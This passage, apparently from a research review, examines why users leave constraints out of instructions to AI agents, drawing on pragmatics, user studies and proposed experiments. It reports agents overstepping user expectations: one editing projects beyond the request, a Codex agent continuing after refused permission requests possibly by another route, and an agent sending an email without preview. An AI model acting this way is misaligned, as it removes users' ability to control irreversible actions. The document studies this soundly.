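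All 21 participants held the go-between theory of ChatGPT, and none of them included OpenAI, the company that runs it, in their explanation. They generally trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini. This may be because they left OpenAI out, though their existing opinions of Google could also account for some of the difference. Leaving OpenAI out is a mistake, because people who type their details into ChatGPT are giving them to OpenAI.

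The participants were also explaining hotel booking, which ChatGPT could not yet do directly from its own interface, even with the Expedia plugin. It still asked for names and credit card details when told to book a hotel, so users had good reason to think that it could. Both companies have since changed their products to avoid asking for financial information.

People trying Operator and Manus often overestimated or underestimated what the agent could do. Operator could not make slides on its own, so it repeatedly asked users to click "Take Over" and sign in to Google Slides. One participant thought this meant they had to make the slides themselves, and complained of "throwing the job back at me". Another was surprised that Manus built the slides as web pages. When the agent got stuck, often without an error message, some users blamed their own computer's security settings or their lack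 of experience.

Professionals know more about how agents work, but they also have trouble following what an agent is doing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, most of whom used agents daily, between June and August 2026, and then surveyed another 115. The practitioners' understanding came mainly from the changes they saw an agent make, its logs and the reasoning it displayed. They were less sure how it decided what to do, when it would request permission or how it used their data. One reported understanding "only observable things". Another could not tell what an agent's subagents (helpers it starts to work on parts of a task) were doing or what instructions they had.

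Seventy-three percent of survey respondents said they fully understood agents' behaviour, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Unlike a survey, an interviewer can ask follow-up questions that expose gaps in understanding. Nobody tested the survey respondents' understanding. Of these respondents, 62.6% also said they sometimes doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed, so more than a third must have reported both full understanding and doubt.

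Most respondents (73.9%) reviewed an agent's changes by hand. This is a sensible way to learn what the agent did, but it helps less in predicting what it will do next. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. The agent had permission to do this, but the interviewee had apparently assumed it would change only the project in the request.

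This assumption is true when the software enforces it. If a sandbox contains only one project, the agent can't edit the others. GitHub's coding agent can save its work to a separate branch but can't push changes directly to a project's main version. A programmer who believes "it can't change the main version" is right about that agent, but may be wrong about one running on their own computer.

### Whether it will stop and ask

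Some of the people trying agents for the first time expected the agents to ask more questions than they did. One wanted Manus or Operator to ask how many beds were needed and whether the room should overlook the pool or the plaza. Another thought the slides covered 70 to 80% of what was needed, and was waiting to be asked for more information. A third described cases where the AI "doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

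This last remark comes closest in these studies to linking a folk theory to something a user left out. The participant described something that goes unsaid because it is obvious to a person. However, the remark came from a usability session, and the researchers did not record what participants believed before they wrote their prompts, so they can't say how often people left something out because they expected to be asked about it.

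An agent may stop to get permission or to find out what the user prefers, and people may also confuse the two. Operator stopped so that users could sign in to Google Slides, but that didn't mean it would stop to ask how they wanted the slides to look. Similarly, a programmer might believe that an agent asks before it does anything because it requests approval for every file it edits, even if it never asks whether the programmer wants those files changed.

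Whether an agent asks for permission depends largely on its settings, which users can change without much thought. Some coding agents let people approve an action once or grant a broader permission that lasts for the session or longer. People who choose the broader option see fewer permission requests. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 20.6% said they approve requests by default. Other interviewees switched the requests off.

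Even a refusal may rule out less than the user thinks. One interviewee was fixing a bug with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in a mode that was supposed to request permission, and turned down several requests. Eventually the requests stopped, but the agent kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or another way to do what they had refused. Salerno and colleagues point out that current systems make it hard to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. A person who denies an agent's request to delete some emails may believe that those emails are now safe, when the refusal ruled out only that command.

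## How a belief about the agent decides what the user leaves out

The proposed link between folk theories and omissions depends on people saying what they think the listener needs to hear. A user who thinks that refusing one command has made their emails safe won't type "and don't delete them some other way either", because they see no need to.

### Saying as much as the listener needs

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that people in a conversation normally cooperate and expect each other to contribute what their shared purpose requires at that point. His two maxims of quantity are to give as much information as the purpose requires and to give no more. In his example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

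Grice had doubts about his second maxim, which is not to say too much, because saying too much might only waste time. But it can also mislead. He wrote his maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, but noted that they should also cover directing what other people do, which is the purpose of a request to an agent.

Speakers tailor what they say to particular people, which *Audience design in meaning and reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982) calls "audience design". In one of its examples, Anne mentions to Pierre "the man you met yesterday". Pierre met many men yesterday, but Anne knows about only one, Jacques, so Pierre works out that she means him. Anne can be brief because each of them knows what the other knows.

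Speakers can't directly observe what other people know, so they estimate their common ground from three kinds of evidence listed by Clark and Murphy: the communities both people belong to, what they have seen or done together, and what they have already said to each other. With an agent, all three are less reliable. The inbox user may assume that the agent knows what any office worker knows, such as not to destroy letters from a lawyer. The agent can read the inbox, but it wasn't there for this morning's phone call about the court date. Compaction may also have removed an instruction from early in the session.

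### When the listener is a machine

According to *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire* (Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues, 2023), a speaker's partner model influences what they say to a partner, how they say it and which tasks they trust the partner with. People start with a general model, based on stereotypes and on similar partners they have met, and may replace it with a more specific one as they gain experience. A first-time user of an agent probably starts with a general model of chatbots.

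Researchers find it hard to show that what speakers believe about a partner affects what they say, because human partners also differ in how they behave. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) explains how to separate the two using computers. Researchers can give every participant the same scripted partner, telling half that it is a person and half that it is a computer. If the two groups then speak differently, the belief must be the cause.

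*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments in which participants took turns with a partner, choosing the picture that matched the partner's description and then naming a picture themselves. People tend to reuse a partner's words, so someone who would normally say "sofa" may say "couch" after the partner has. Participants did this more when they thought the partner was a computer, and more with a computer that the researchers had presented as less capable. They seem to have chosen words they thought a limited partner would understand.

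Other experiments did not find this effect. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes work in which people rated a robotic voice as a less competent and flexible partner than a more human-sounding one, yet reused its words and grammar just as much. They also treated computers and people alike. Priming is a likely explanation, since a word you have just heard comes to mind more easily, whatever you think of the speaker.

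Researchers have usually inferred the partner model from people's language, which makes it hard to tell whether a belief changed, the language changed, or both. Doyle and colleagues developed an 18-item questionnaire to measure the belief separately. In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) gave it to people before and after a naming game with a computer voice that either spoke fluently or hesitated with "uh" and "um". Among the 56 people they analysed, ratings of the fluent voice's competence fell after the game, while ratings of the hesitant voice held steady. It remained unclear whether the hesitations affected how people described the objects, so beliefs about a partner can change without a clear change in how people talk to it.

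These experiments support the idea that beliefs about a machine can sometimes affect wording, but none tested whether people left out constraints, so applying the results to unstated constraints is still an inference. A person choosing between "sofa" and "couch" also has nothing at stake if the partner misunderstands.

### A rule for when to state a constraint

A simple rule shows how this step could work. Let *q* be the user's estimate of the probability that the agent will break a constraint if nobody states it. Let *L* be the loss if that happens, and *c* the effort of stating the constraint, in the same units. The user states the constraint when

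*q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that permanently deleting the wrong emails would cost the inbox user 200 euros in time and trouble, and that thinking of the constraint and typing it takes effort worth 0.50 euros. If the user believes the agent has a 0.1% chance of permanently deleting anything important, the expected loss is 0.20 euros. That is less than the effort, so the user leaves the constraint out. If the true probability is 20%, the expected loss is 40 euros, which is 80 times the value of the effort saved.

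The user made a sensible decision based on a bad estimate. The threshold for stating the constraint is *c*/*L*, here 0.25%. A mistaken belief causes an omission only when the user's estimate is below this threshold and the true probability is above it. Someone who puts the risk at 5% is also wrong, but would state the constraint anyway. If the emails were worth only 2 euros, even the true risk of 20% would give an expected loss of 0.40 euros, so leaving the constraint out would be reasonable. The user's theory would then be wrong but harmless, as the valve theory of thermostats is on most days.

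The numbers are made up, and people don't do this calculation before they type. The rule also depends on the agent always obeying a stated constraint. If the agent would still break it 5% of the time, stating it reduces the expected loss from 40 euros to 10, which is still well worth the effort. But a user who believes that agents ignore such instructions has no reason to write one, however worried they are about their mail, and would do better to change the agent's permissions.

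The effort of stating constraints also adds up. Suppose the user could think of 100 constraints, each with a 0.1% risk and a possible loss of 200 euros. Stating them all would take 50 euros' worth of effort to prevent an expected loss of 20 euros. If the estimates are right, the user should leave out all 100. An agent deciding whether to ask a clarifying question faces a similar trade-off, because asking interrupts the user.

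### Three routes to an omission

The estimate *q* combines the user's beliefs about whether the agent can do the thing and whether it would if it could. Either belief can make the estimate too low. The user may also never make an estimate.

Some users know that the agent can permanently delete mail but expect it to understand, as a good assistant would, that people don't want to lose letters from their lawyer, so they don't tell it to keep them. Others leave the instruction out because they expect the agent to ask before it deletes anything. Becker, Doyle and Edwards (2022) argue in *Embrace your incompetence!* that human-sounding voices and names lead people to overrate what a system can understand and, at first, to talk to it as they would to a person. They were writing about voice assistants, whose users soon ran into misunderstandings. Users may take longer to notice what an agent doesn't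 know if it writes fluently and rarely misreads a sentence.

Others think the agent cannot take the action. One example is the programmer who believed a coding agent couldn't read the files listed in .gitignore. These users don't need an opinion about the agent's judgment, because they don't think the agent will have a decision to make.

These two beliefs can lead to the same request. One user might be certain that the agent can permanently delete mail but see only a 0.1% chance that it would. Another might see a 0.2% chance that the agent can do this and a 50% chance that it would if it could. Both put the chance of permanent deletion at 0.1% and type "clear out my inbox". A notice that the agent can permanently delete mail would raise the second user's estimate to 50% and the expected loss to 100 euros, but it wouldn't change the first user's estimate, because that user already knew.

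Finally, some users never think of the action, so they have no estimate to apply the rule to. The inbox user may consider only what their mail program has buttons for, such as archiving, deleting and filing. An agent might also unsubscribe from mailing lists, answer old messages, or set up a filter that deletes future mail. One participant described something like this, saying that the AI doesn't think to ask and the user doesn't think to tell it.

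It's debatable whether this route involves a mistaken theory of AI. If the user pictures the agent as a faster mail program, that limits what they think of. But the same user might not have thought to warn a human assistant about the filter either.

### Expecting a literal agent

The opposite belief should lead people to say more. A user who thinks the agent will do exactly what the words say might see a 50% chance that "clear out my inbox" will destroy something important. By the same rule, they would state any constraint whose violation would cost them more than one euro.

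*How People Talk to Computers, Robots, and Other Artificial Communication Partners* (Fischer, 2006) offers some evidence for this. Fischer analysed recordings of people who thought they were making appointments with a computer or giving directions to a robot. The machine's responses followed a fixed script with frequent failures, so users had to keep rephrasing. One user told a robot to go left to two boxes and, when that failed, specified a turn of about 30 degrees. People making appointments often added the year to the date. Fischer concluded that users expect machines to need formal, exact language.

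But in these examples, users added the extra detail after something had gone wrong. Some of it may have been a reaction to the failure, since people also add detail when another person doesn't understand them. The users were also clarifying what they wanted, such as a date or a direction, rather than listing things the machine must not do.

People who think a machine is limited don't always say more. *What Do We See in Them?* (Doyle, Clark and Cowan, 2021) reviews studies in which people used fewer pronouns but also more concise sentences with machines than with other people. Replacing "it" with "the invoice" makes a request more explicit without adding information.

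Expecting an agent to take instructions literally could even lead users to leave out some constraints. A user who worries that "clear out my inbox" might make the agent delete everything may tell it to keep their lawyer's emails. But the same user may say nothing about sending replies, because they expect a literal agent to do only what it was asked to do.

### Omissions that need no mistaken theory

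Users may leave out the same constraints for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as saving effort. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how people in conversation prefer to start with a short description and expand or replace it if the listener needs more, which keeps the total work for both people low. This works well in conversation because a puzzled listener can say so before anything happens. But a user who gives an agent a short request may get the chance to add detail only after the emails are gone.

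A hurried user has a high *c* in the rule. With a meeting in two minutes, avoiding another sentence of typing might be worth 50 euros to them, and they would leave out the constraint even with a correct estimate of the risk. In *Attenuating information in spoken communication*, Galati and Brennan (2010) ask a related question about speech, which is whether speakers shorten what is predictable for the listener or because it is easier for themselves. Branigan and colleagues point out in their 2010 review that modelling a partner takes mental effort, so a busy user may not consult any theory of the agent.

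The user may also leave something out because they don't yet know what they want. Grice observed that the purpose of a conversation may be fixed from the start or develop along the way. The inbox user may have no opinion about ten years of messages from a former choir until they see them in a list marked for deletion. Even a perfect theory of the agent would not help in that case, because the user had no constraint to state when they typed the request.

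People also overestimate how clear they are. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, warned speakers that sentences were ambiguous and asked them to say each one aloud so that a listener would understand one particular meaning. In "Angela shot the man with the gun", for example, either Angela or the man could have the gun. Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that speakers in the 40 pairs were wrong 46% of the time when they thought the listener had understood. They made the opposite mistake, thinking they had failed when they had succeeded, in only 12% of cases.

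People who overheard the sentences and knew what the speaker meant did not consistently make this mistake, so it seems to come from being the speaker and not just from knowing the intended meaning. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes a later experiment in which Chinese speakers thought listeners understood them 70% of the time, which was 26 percentage points too high. The listeners overrated their own understanding by 41 points, so neither side had much reason to stop and check.

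These speakers were talking to other people, so their overconfidence can't have come from a theory of AI. But the experiments dealt with ambiguous sentences, while users often leave a constraint out entirely. Overconfidence could easily explain why a user thinks "don't delete anything important" is clear enough. It can explain a request that never mentions deletion only if the user thinks "clear out" already implies "but keep what matters".

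Participants in Jacka and colleagues' naming game had the same difficulty taking a partner's view. They knew which objects were hidden from their partner, a computer voice, but they often said "the small bone" when only they could see the larger bone, so the word "small" didn't help the partner. People who relied on their own view in this game said too much, but the inbox user who remembers the court case while typing could say too little.

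### Circumstances too familiar to mention

Some facts affect a person's life so constantly that the person doesn't think to mention them. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on this idea with 400 requests for advice, set in more than 80 regions and based on reports by the United Nations and human rights organisations. Each request leaves out a circumstance that limits what the person can do. In one, a doctoral student in the United States can't go to her father's burial because of a travel ban, so advice to apply for an emergency visa is useless to her. Iranmanesh and colleagues call these circumstances constraints, but in this report's terms they are context.

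The researchers wrote the requests themselves, so they assumed that people leave such things out and didn't measure how often they do. The best support for this assumption comes from people who lived in the regions or had done so recently. In a first round of 80 requests, they said that about 90% of the ones they rated sounded like something such a person would write. Across both rounds, they recognised the hidden circumstances in 189 of 200 requests. Leaving those circumstances out would do little harm if the listener were a neighbour.

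The 15 AI models also recognised many of the circumstances but gave advice that didn't fit them. On a scale from 1 to 5, every model scored lower for giving advice the person could follow than for understanding the situation, by 24% on average. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored highest for feasible advice, got 4.17 for feasibility and 4.41 for understanding. Another AI model did the scoring, but on a smaller set its scores agreed closely with those of people from the regions.

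Iranmanesh and colleagues explain the omissions with Grice's maxim that people don't state what they expect the listener to know. If that is right, users leave out familiar facts because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that the AI knows them. But a person may also leave out a fact because they don't think of it, whoever is listening. The inbox user has lived with the court case for a year and might forget to mention it to a new human assistant too.

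### Telling the causes apart

Any of these causes could produce the same short request, so a researcher would have to vary them one at a time and see whether the request changes.

An experiment could hold the agent's behaviour constant, as the experiments on word choice did, and have participants write instructions for the same inbox task. One group would see no notice, another would see a neutral reminder to think about what happens to deleted mail, and a third would learn that the agent can delete mail permanently. The researcher would count the limits each group put on deletion and then ask participants how likely they had thought permanent deletion was, since asking beforehand would remind them of it.

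| Cause of the omission | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The user thinks the agent can't do it | The notice about what the agent can do leads to more limits, but the neutral reminder doesn't |
| The user thinks the agent shares the norm | Neither notice makes much difference, but news that the agent often broke the norm in tests leads to more limits |
| The user never thought of the action | The neutral reminder is enough to produce more limits |
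| Stating it takes too much effort | More time or ready-made options lead to more limits, while estimates of the risk stay the same |
| The user has no settled preference | The user can't name a limit when asked, or changes it after seeing the emails |
| The user overestimates how clear the request is | The user thinks the request already rules out the action, but other readers disagree |
| The circumstance is too familiar | The user can explain it at once when asked, and also leaves it out for a human stranger |

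The results would rarely be this clear. Even a neutral reminder might make users think that permanent deletion is possible, and one person can be both in a hurry and mistaken about the agent. The reported estimates would help, because underestimating the risk can't explain why a user who knew it was 20% still left out the limit.

Comparing users' requests to an agent with their requests to a human assistant may not reveal whether a mistaken theory of AI caused them to leave something out. A hurried user would leave out the same limits for both, but so would a user who mistakenly believes that the agent has a human assistant's common sense.

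## What studies show about the instructions people give to AI

When researchers asked the same people to write instructions for an AI agent and for a human colleague, the instructions for the AI were about twice as long. One might expect them to be shorter if people leave limits out because they overestimate AI agents.

### Writing for a colleague and for an AI

Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to imagine managing a new team member and to describe a project that would take the newcomer a few months. Participants chose their own projects, such as planning a home renovation in San Francisco or building a musical instrument played with gestures. They spent 20 minutes writing for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing for an AI. The researchers varied which came first and gave no advice on how to write for either. Participants knew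 that the AI was competent, used the latest models, and could search the internet, run code and write documents.

The versions for the AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for the colleague. Lengths varied a great deal between participants, with standard deviations of 220 and 132 words respectively.

The participant with the renovation asked the colleague to review San Francisco's building codes and possible pitfalls. They gave the AI the same text plus a list of places to look, including the building department, the planning department and social media posts by people who had recently renovated. In the interview, the participant said that if a person didn't know to go to the planning department, they shouldn't have hired that person.

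Participants mainly added three things for the AI. All 16 of them specified outputs, such as a score from 0 to 100 for the novelty of a research idea. Eight named the sources the AI should use. About half said when it had to check in. One wanted a daily report, and another told the AI to wait for approval of its search criteria before looking for literature. The outputs define the goal, the sources provide context, and the check-ins are constraints on how long the AI may work alone.

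Petridis et al. compare instructions written for a colleague to a compass, which gives a direction, and those written for an AI to railway tracks. Interview participants expected the AI to follow the wording of an instruction but miss its purpose. They also thought it wouldn't stop by itself, and one expected it to "steamroll right ahead". A software engineer worried that an AI told only to use a database would pick a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would see that the project needed something simpler. These people wrote more to prevent the misunderstandings they expected, as the rule for stating a constraint predicts. The participant who demanded daily reports even gave the AI permission to explore freely, which participants didn't think a colleague needed.

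Some of the extra length may have been unrelated to misunderstandings. Participants thought of a colleague's attention as limited and an AI's as unlimited, which may be easier to believe when an employer pays for the computing. One said that an AI would not feel "overwhelmed or insulted" by a mass of material. So even someone with complete confidence in the AI could have sent it a longer document.

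### More words, but not necessarily more limits

The study by Petridis and colleagues is evidence against the claim that people tell AI less than they would tell a person, but it doesn't show that they tell AI enough. A new colleague also has professional training, knows how the company works and can ask questions about the project. An AI without these advantages might need far more than an extra 171 words.

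The additions were also mostly about the work. The researchers published examples from four participants because many other documents were confidential. In those four, the text added for the AI covers what to produce, what to read, how to write and when to report. None of it limits spending, contact with outsiders or changes to existing files. Most of the projects involved research or design, so participants may not have thought of such risks. But the inbox user could also write 346 words about which folders to create without mentioning permanent deletion.

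Check-ins can partly make up for this, because they give the user a chance to object to something they hadn't thought of. But a report every evening comes too late to stop an email that the agent sends at noon.

The participants were also unusual. Petridis and colleagues recruited all 16 from their own employer, Google DeepMind, and chose people with long experience of coding and research agents. Many write specifications at work. The researchers think less technical people with the same doubts might give informal instructions or avoid delegating altogether.

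Participants had in mind AI that ran on 2025 models (Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5). People who use newer agents may expect them to understand more. Petridis and colleagues also suggest that users may relax their instructions as they come to trust an AI, as managers do with new employees. If that's right, experienced users could leave out more limits than beginners, but participants in this study wrote instructions only once.

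No one ran the specifications either, so it isn't clear whether the extra detail helped or whether participants were right to expect the AI to follow instructions literally.

The study doesn't show whether believing that an AI takes instructions literally leads people to write longer ones. It compares two readers, a colleague and an AI, and most participants described the AI in similar ways. To test the effect of the belief, researchers would need to compare people who hold it with people who don't.

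### Shorter and blunter messages

Everyday messages to AI differ greatly from these specifications. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages people sent to human agents and to chatbots when explaining what they needed. An AI model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The differences in informativeness and explicitness were only half a percent and not statistically significant.

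Zhang and Yu describe the messages to chatbots as shorter and more direct, though they don't publish word counts. But a message can leave out courtesies and still include everything the chatbot needs. In their example of the terse style, an AI model rewrote a polite request for help with a trip as "paris next month. flights hotels?" The rewritten message still contains the destination, the date and the two things the traveller wants.

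This comparison therefore gives no sign that people leave more out when they write to a chatbot, but it can't rule that out, because the scoring didn't cover limits on what the chatbot may do. Zhang and Yu suggest that users are blunter with chatbots because they see them as less socially sensitive, but the researchers didn't ask users about this. They also didn't assign people at random to a human or a chatbot, so the two groups may have had different problems to solve.

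People also pick up words from AI about as much as they do from each other. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) analysed 5,000 English conversations with ChatGPT and two collections of conversations between people, and scored how much more likely someone was to use a kind of word when the other party had just used it. For common nouns, the score was 0.141 for ChatGPT users and between 0.103 and 0.132 for people talking to people. For function words, such as articles and pronouns, it was 0.035 for ChatGPT users and between 0.020 and 0.036 for people talking to people.

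Branigan and colleagues found that people reused more words with a computer than with a person. Blevins, by contrast, suggests that people adapt to a conversation partner largely unconsciously, and that they do so with a model much as they do with each other once it writes fluently enough. The conversations Blevins studied involved GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the similarity may be even greater with newer models. But similar wording doesn't show that people give an AI the same limits they would give a person, since someone who picks up the agent's word "archive" may still say nothing about deletion.

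### When a short instruction is enough

An instruction can be very short if the user sees each result and can undo it. In *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had people recreate pictures of animals by vibe coding, which means describing what you want and letting an AI write the code. In each of 15 rounds, a participant chose the better of the last two attempts and wrote an instruction for the next one.

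In a study where people guided an AI's pictures over several rounds, their instructions averaged about 18 words. When an AI model took over the participants' role, its instructions averaged 755 words. The pictures guided by people got better over the rounds, while those guided by the model got worse, even when its instructions were limited to 10, 20 or 30 words. The people did well because they noticed what was wrong with the current picture and asked for a change, not simply because they were brief.

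Being able to undo a change also mattered. When the researchers made every change permanent by removing the choice between the last two attempts, human-led pictures came out worse. The task also had few constraints that people could leave out. A bad instruction could result in a penguin with a strange beak, but not in an unwanted email or a deleted file. An eighteen-word instruction might therefore be long enough for drawing a penguin but far too short for managing an inbox.

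A short request may also rely on instructions that the agent already has. *Codified Context* (2026) describes 283 sessions on one software project in which the agent could use a large store of prepared information. More than 80% of the 2,801 human prompts were 100 words or fewer. This is consistent with people writing less when the agent already has the background, but confirming it would require a comparison with a similar project that lacked the prepared information.

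Long instructions can be just as misleading to a researcher trying to infer what a user believes. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for agents, observes that very few people write a full page of precise requirements by hand. When an agent receives one, an AI has usually written it and nobody has checked the details. A user who asks a chatbot to turn "clear out my inbox" into a detailed plan may get a page of limits they never considered, or one that omits the limit they care about.

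The best place to look for the limits programmers set may be their standing instruction files, which agents read at the start of a session. Chatlatanagulchai and Li (2025) studied 2,303 of these files from 1,925 software projects in *Agent READMEs*. About 76% covered testing and 71% gave implementation details, but only 14.8% covered security and 14.5% performance.

Programmers may leave this gap in their instructions because they believe the agent will write secure code anyway, rely on separate security checks, or have not thought about security. The security figure covers requirements for the finished code, not limits on what the agent may do while writing it.

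### Limits that come up later

Programmers also state many of their requirements after seeing what the agent has done. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in another 4.5%. The agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification.

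Baumann and colleagues used an AI model to sort the sessions by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work. Another type was the "vague requester", who leaves decisions to the agent. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that vague instructions give an agent both the work of doing a task and a lot of control over how to do it.

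Some of these corrections must have stated limits that the user had left out earlier, but others would have been about bugs or a change of mind. The researchers didn't separate the two kinds. Their volunteers were early adopters working on public projects, who could discard bad code before it did any harm. Only about 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the users' saved work.

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The agent had to look up a payment deadline, compare internship offers, plan a schedule, check whether an assignment was ready to submit, and write and send an email to a professor. The email was harder to take back than the results of the other tasks.

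After each task, students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting. The average was 4.65 for the email task and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 students commented that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. Most still thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues coined the term "delegation regret" for this reaction.

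Students also rated the email the least successful on average (3.70), so some may have been unhappy with what it said as well as with how it was sent. Students did not always want more control when more was at stake. The researchers considered the assignment check the riskiest task, yet it was the one where students least wanted to approve the agent's actions. The agent only identified the right file, and the student still had to submit it.

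One student told OpenClaw to send an email once it was written, and the agent did. The student said only afterwards that there "should exist a guardrail" to stop the agent from sending anything a person hadn't reviewed.

Pochampally and colleagues infer from this that the student expected a pause. But the student may have used "should" to describe how a good agent ought to behave, without predicting that this one would. The difference matters because a user has a reason to leave out "show me first" if they predict that the agent will ask, but not if they merely think it ought to.

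Before the tasks, 15 of the 20 students named security and unintended actions as a concern, but none of them got a preview of the email. The researchers analysed ratings and comments, not the prompts, so it isn't clear whether anyone had asked for one.

The surprise was smaller in the schedule task. The schedule was useful, but eight students hadn't expected the agent to save a file to their folder. Few people would think to write "don't save a file" when they ask for a schedule. It seems more likely that the students had never thought of this possibility than that they had considered it and thought it unlikely.

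These results come from a small group using one agent set up to send emails without a preview. The task description also told students to have the email sent, so the omission was not entirely theirs. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the email went to a test account. Pochampally and colleagues expect stronger reactions when the email and the professor are real.

### What people say they want

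The students' ratings show what people want when asked directly about approval, but people are much less likely to bring it up themselves. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine imaginary tasks, each from a different area of life, such as travel, health or personal finance. If they wanted an AI to do any part of a task, they described in their own words how it should do it.

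Some of the answers set clear limits. One person wanted an AI to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Another wanted it to work autonomously but leave major changes for them to review. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the person makes the final decision.

People asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself in 48.0% of the 2,156 answers that the researchers could classify. They explicitly mentioned review, approval or some other form of control in only 8.8%.

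The other 91.2% didn't necessarily want the AI to act without approval. Many of the tasks, such as finding a recipe, don't require approval. About two-thirds of all answers asked the AI to help or work alongside the person, and some people may have assumed they would make the final decision. An agent given the same words as an instruction might not make that assumption.

The gap between 4.65 out of 5 and 8.8% is therefore striking but hard to interpret. The first figure comes from students who had just watched an agent send an email in their name, and the second from people imagining a wide range of tasks. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were also describing how they would like an AI to work, not instructing an agent that was about to act. A fairer test would ask one group an open question and another group a direct one about the same task.

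### How much of the link researchers have tested

To show that a folk theory leads to an omission, researchers need evidence that people hold the belief, that they leave out the limit, and that the belief causes the omission. In the table, "measured" means researchers counted or rated something across a group, and "suggested" means the evidence comes from interviews, comments or indirect signs.

| Belief about the agent | Do people hold it? | What it should lead them to leave out | Do they leave it out? | Does the belief cause this? |
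|---|---|---|---|---|
| It takes instructions literally | Suggested by the interviews of Petridis and colleagues | Limits on actions they didn't request, although they should give more detail about the task | Untested for limits; the extra detail is measured | Suggested for the extra detail; untested for limits |
| It will ask before doing anything serious | Suggested by remarks from first-time users of agents | "Show me before you send it" | Suggested by the comments that Pochampally and colleagues collected, and by the 8.8% in the survey | Untested |
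| It can't take the action | Suggested by first-time users who underestimated their agents | Any ban on the action | Untested | Untested |
| It knows what people normally mind | Suggested by first-time users who came to see the agent as an assistant | Limits that a sensible person would respect anyway | Measured for security in the files studied by Chatlatanagulchai and Li, though programmers may cover it elsewhere | Untested |
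| It remembers earlier instructions | Suggested by interviews about ChatGPT's memory | Reminders of limits they stated before | Suggested for background information; untested for limits | Untested |

The last column has the weakest evidence, and more surveys of beliefs or larger collections of prompts would not strengthen it. Someone who believes an agent will ask first may also be more trusting, busier or less experienced than someone who doesn't, and any of these could lead them to write a shorter request.

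### The missing experiment

Researchers could settle the question by randomly varying people's beliefs and counting the constraints they then state. Chen and colleagues used videos to randomly vary beliefs, but didn't ask anyone to write an instruction.

For the second half, participants could write a request to an agent that will clear out their inbox. One group would learn that the agent asks before doing anything it can't undo, another that it finishes without asking, and a third would learn neither. What the groups are told about the agent shouldn't mention deletion or sending, because a warning about permanent deletion would remind people of the action as well as change what they believe about the agent.

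After writing the request, participants would say how likely they thought the agent was to ask before acting, which would show whether the message had changed their belief. They would then see a list of things the agent could have done, such as permanently deleting old messages or replying in their name, and mark the ones they would have minded. Each marked action that their request didn't rule out would count as an omission. The people checking the requests against the list shouldn't know which message each participant saw.

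The list would show whether users cared about limits they didn't state, which an outsider can't tell from collections of real prompts. Some people would probably decide they minded an action only when they saw it on the list. But that should happen in all three groups, so it wouldn't explain a difference between them.

Researchers could also give participants the information that the agent lacks. In naming games like the one used by Jacka and colleagues, researchers control which objects both partners can see. In an inbox experiment, they could similarly tell participants about a court case that the agent has no way of knowing about. They would then know exactly what participants needed to tell the agent. However, someone who has just read about the court case is more likely to mention it than someone who has lived with it for a year.

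A convincing result would also be specific. Learning that the agent asks before irreversible actions should make people less likely to forbid permanent deletion, but it shouldn't affect whether they say which folders to use. If both changed, the message might have made people more relaxed about the whole task.

The effect could be fairly small, because it depends on two steps. Suppose the messages change the beliefs of 30% of participants, and half of those people change what they write. The share who forbid permanent deletion might then be 35% in the group whose agent never asks and 20% in the group whose agent does. An experiment would need about 180 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Three groups would total 540 people, fewer than the 604 in Chen and colleagues' second experiment.

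People who write to an imaginary agent have no emails to lose, so they may take less care than they would when giving a real agent access to their own inbox. A stronger version of the study would use a realistic test inbox and let the agent act on the request.

If the groups held different beliefs but stated the same limits, folk theories would probably matter less than haste, habit or not thinking of the action.

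## What agents do when a constraint is missing

An agent has to work with the request it gets, whatever the user's reason for leaving something out. When a user types "clear out my inbox" without mentioning deletion, a constraint is missing, but the agent can start at once because it has a clear job and the tools to do it. If the user leaves out the goal instead, as in "here is my inbox", the agent can only guess or ask.

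### Finished work that breaks the rules

Huang and colleagues measured this difference in October 2026 with AM-Bench. They adapted 48 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, transcribing audio or setting the permissions on a shared folder, from two existing test sets. Each task had one complete version and six that left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing.

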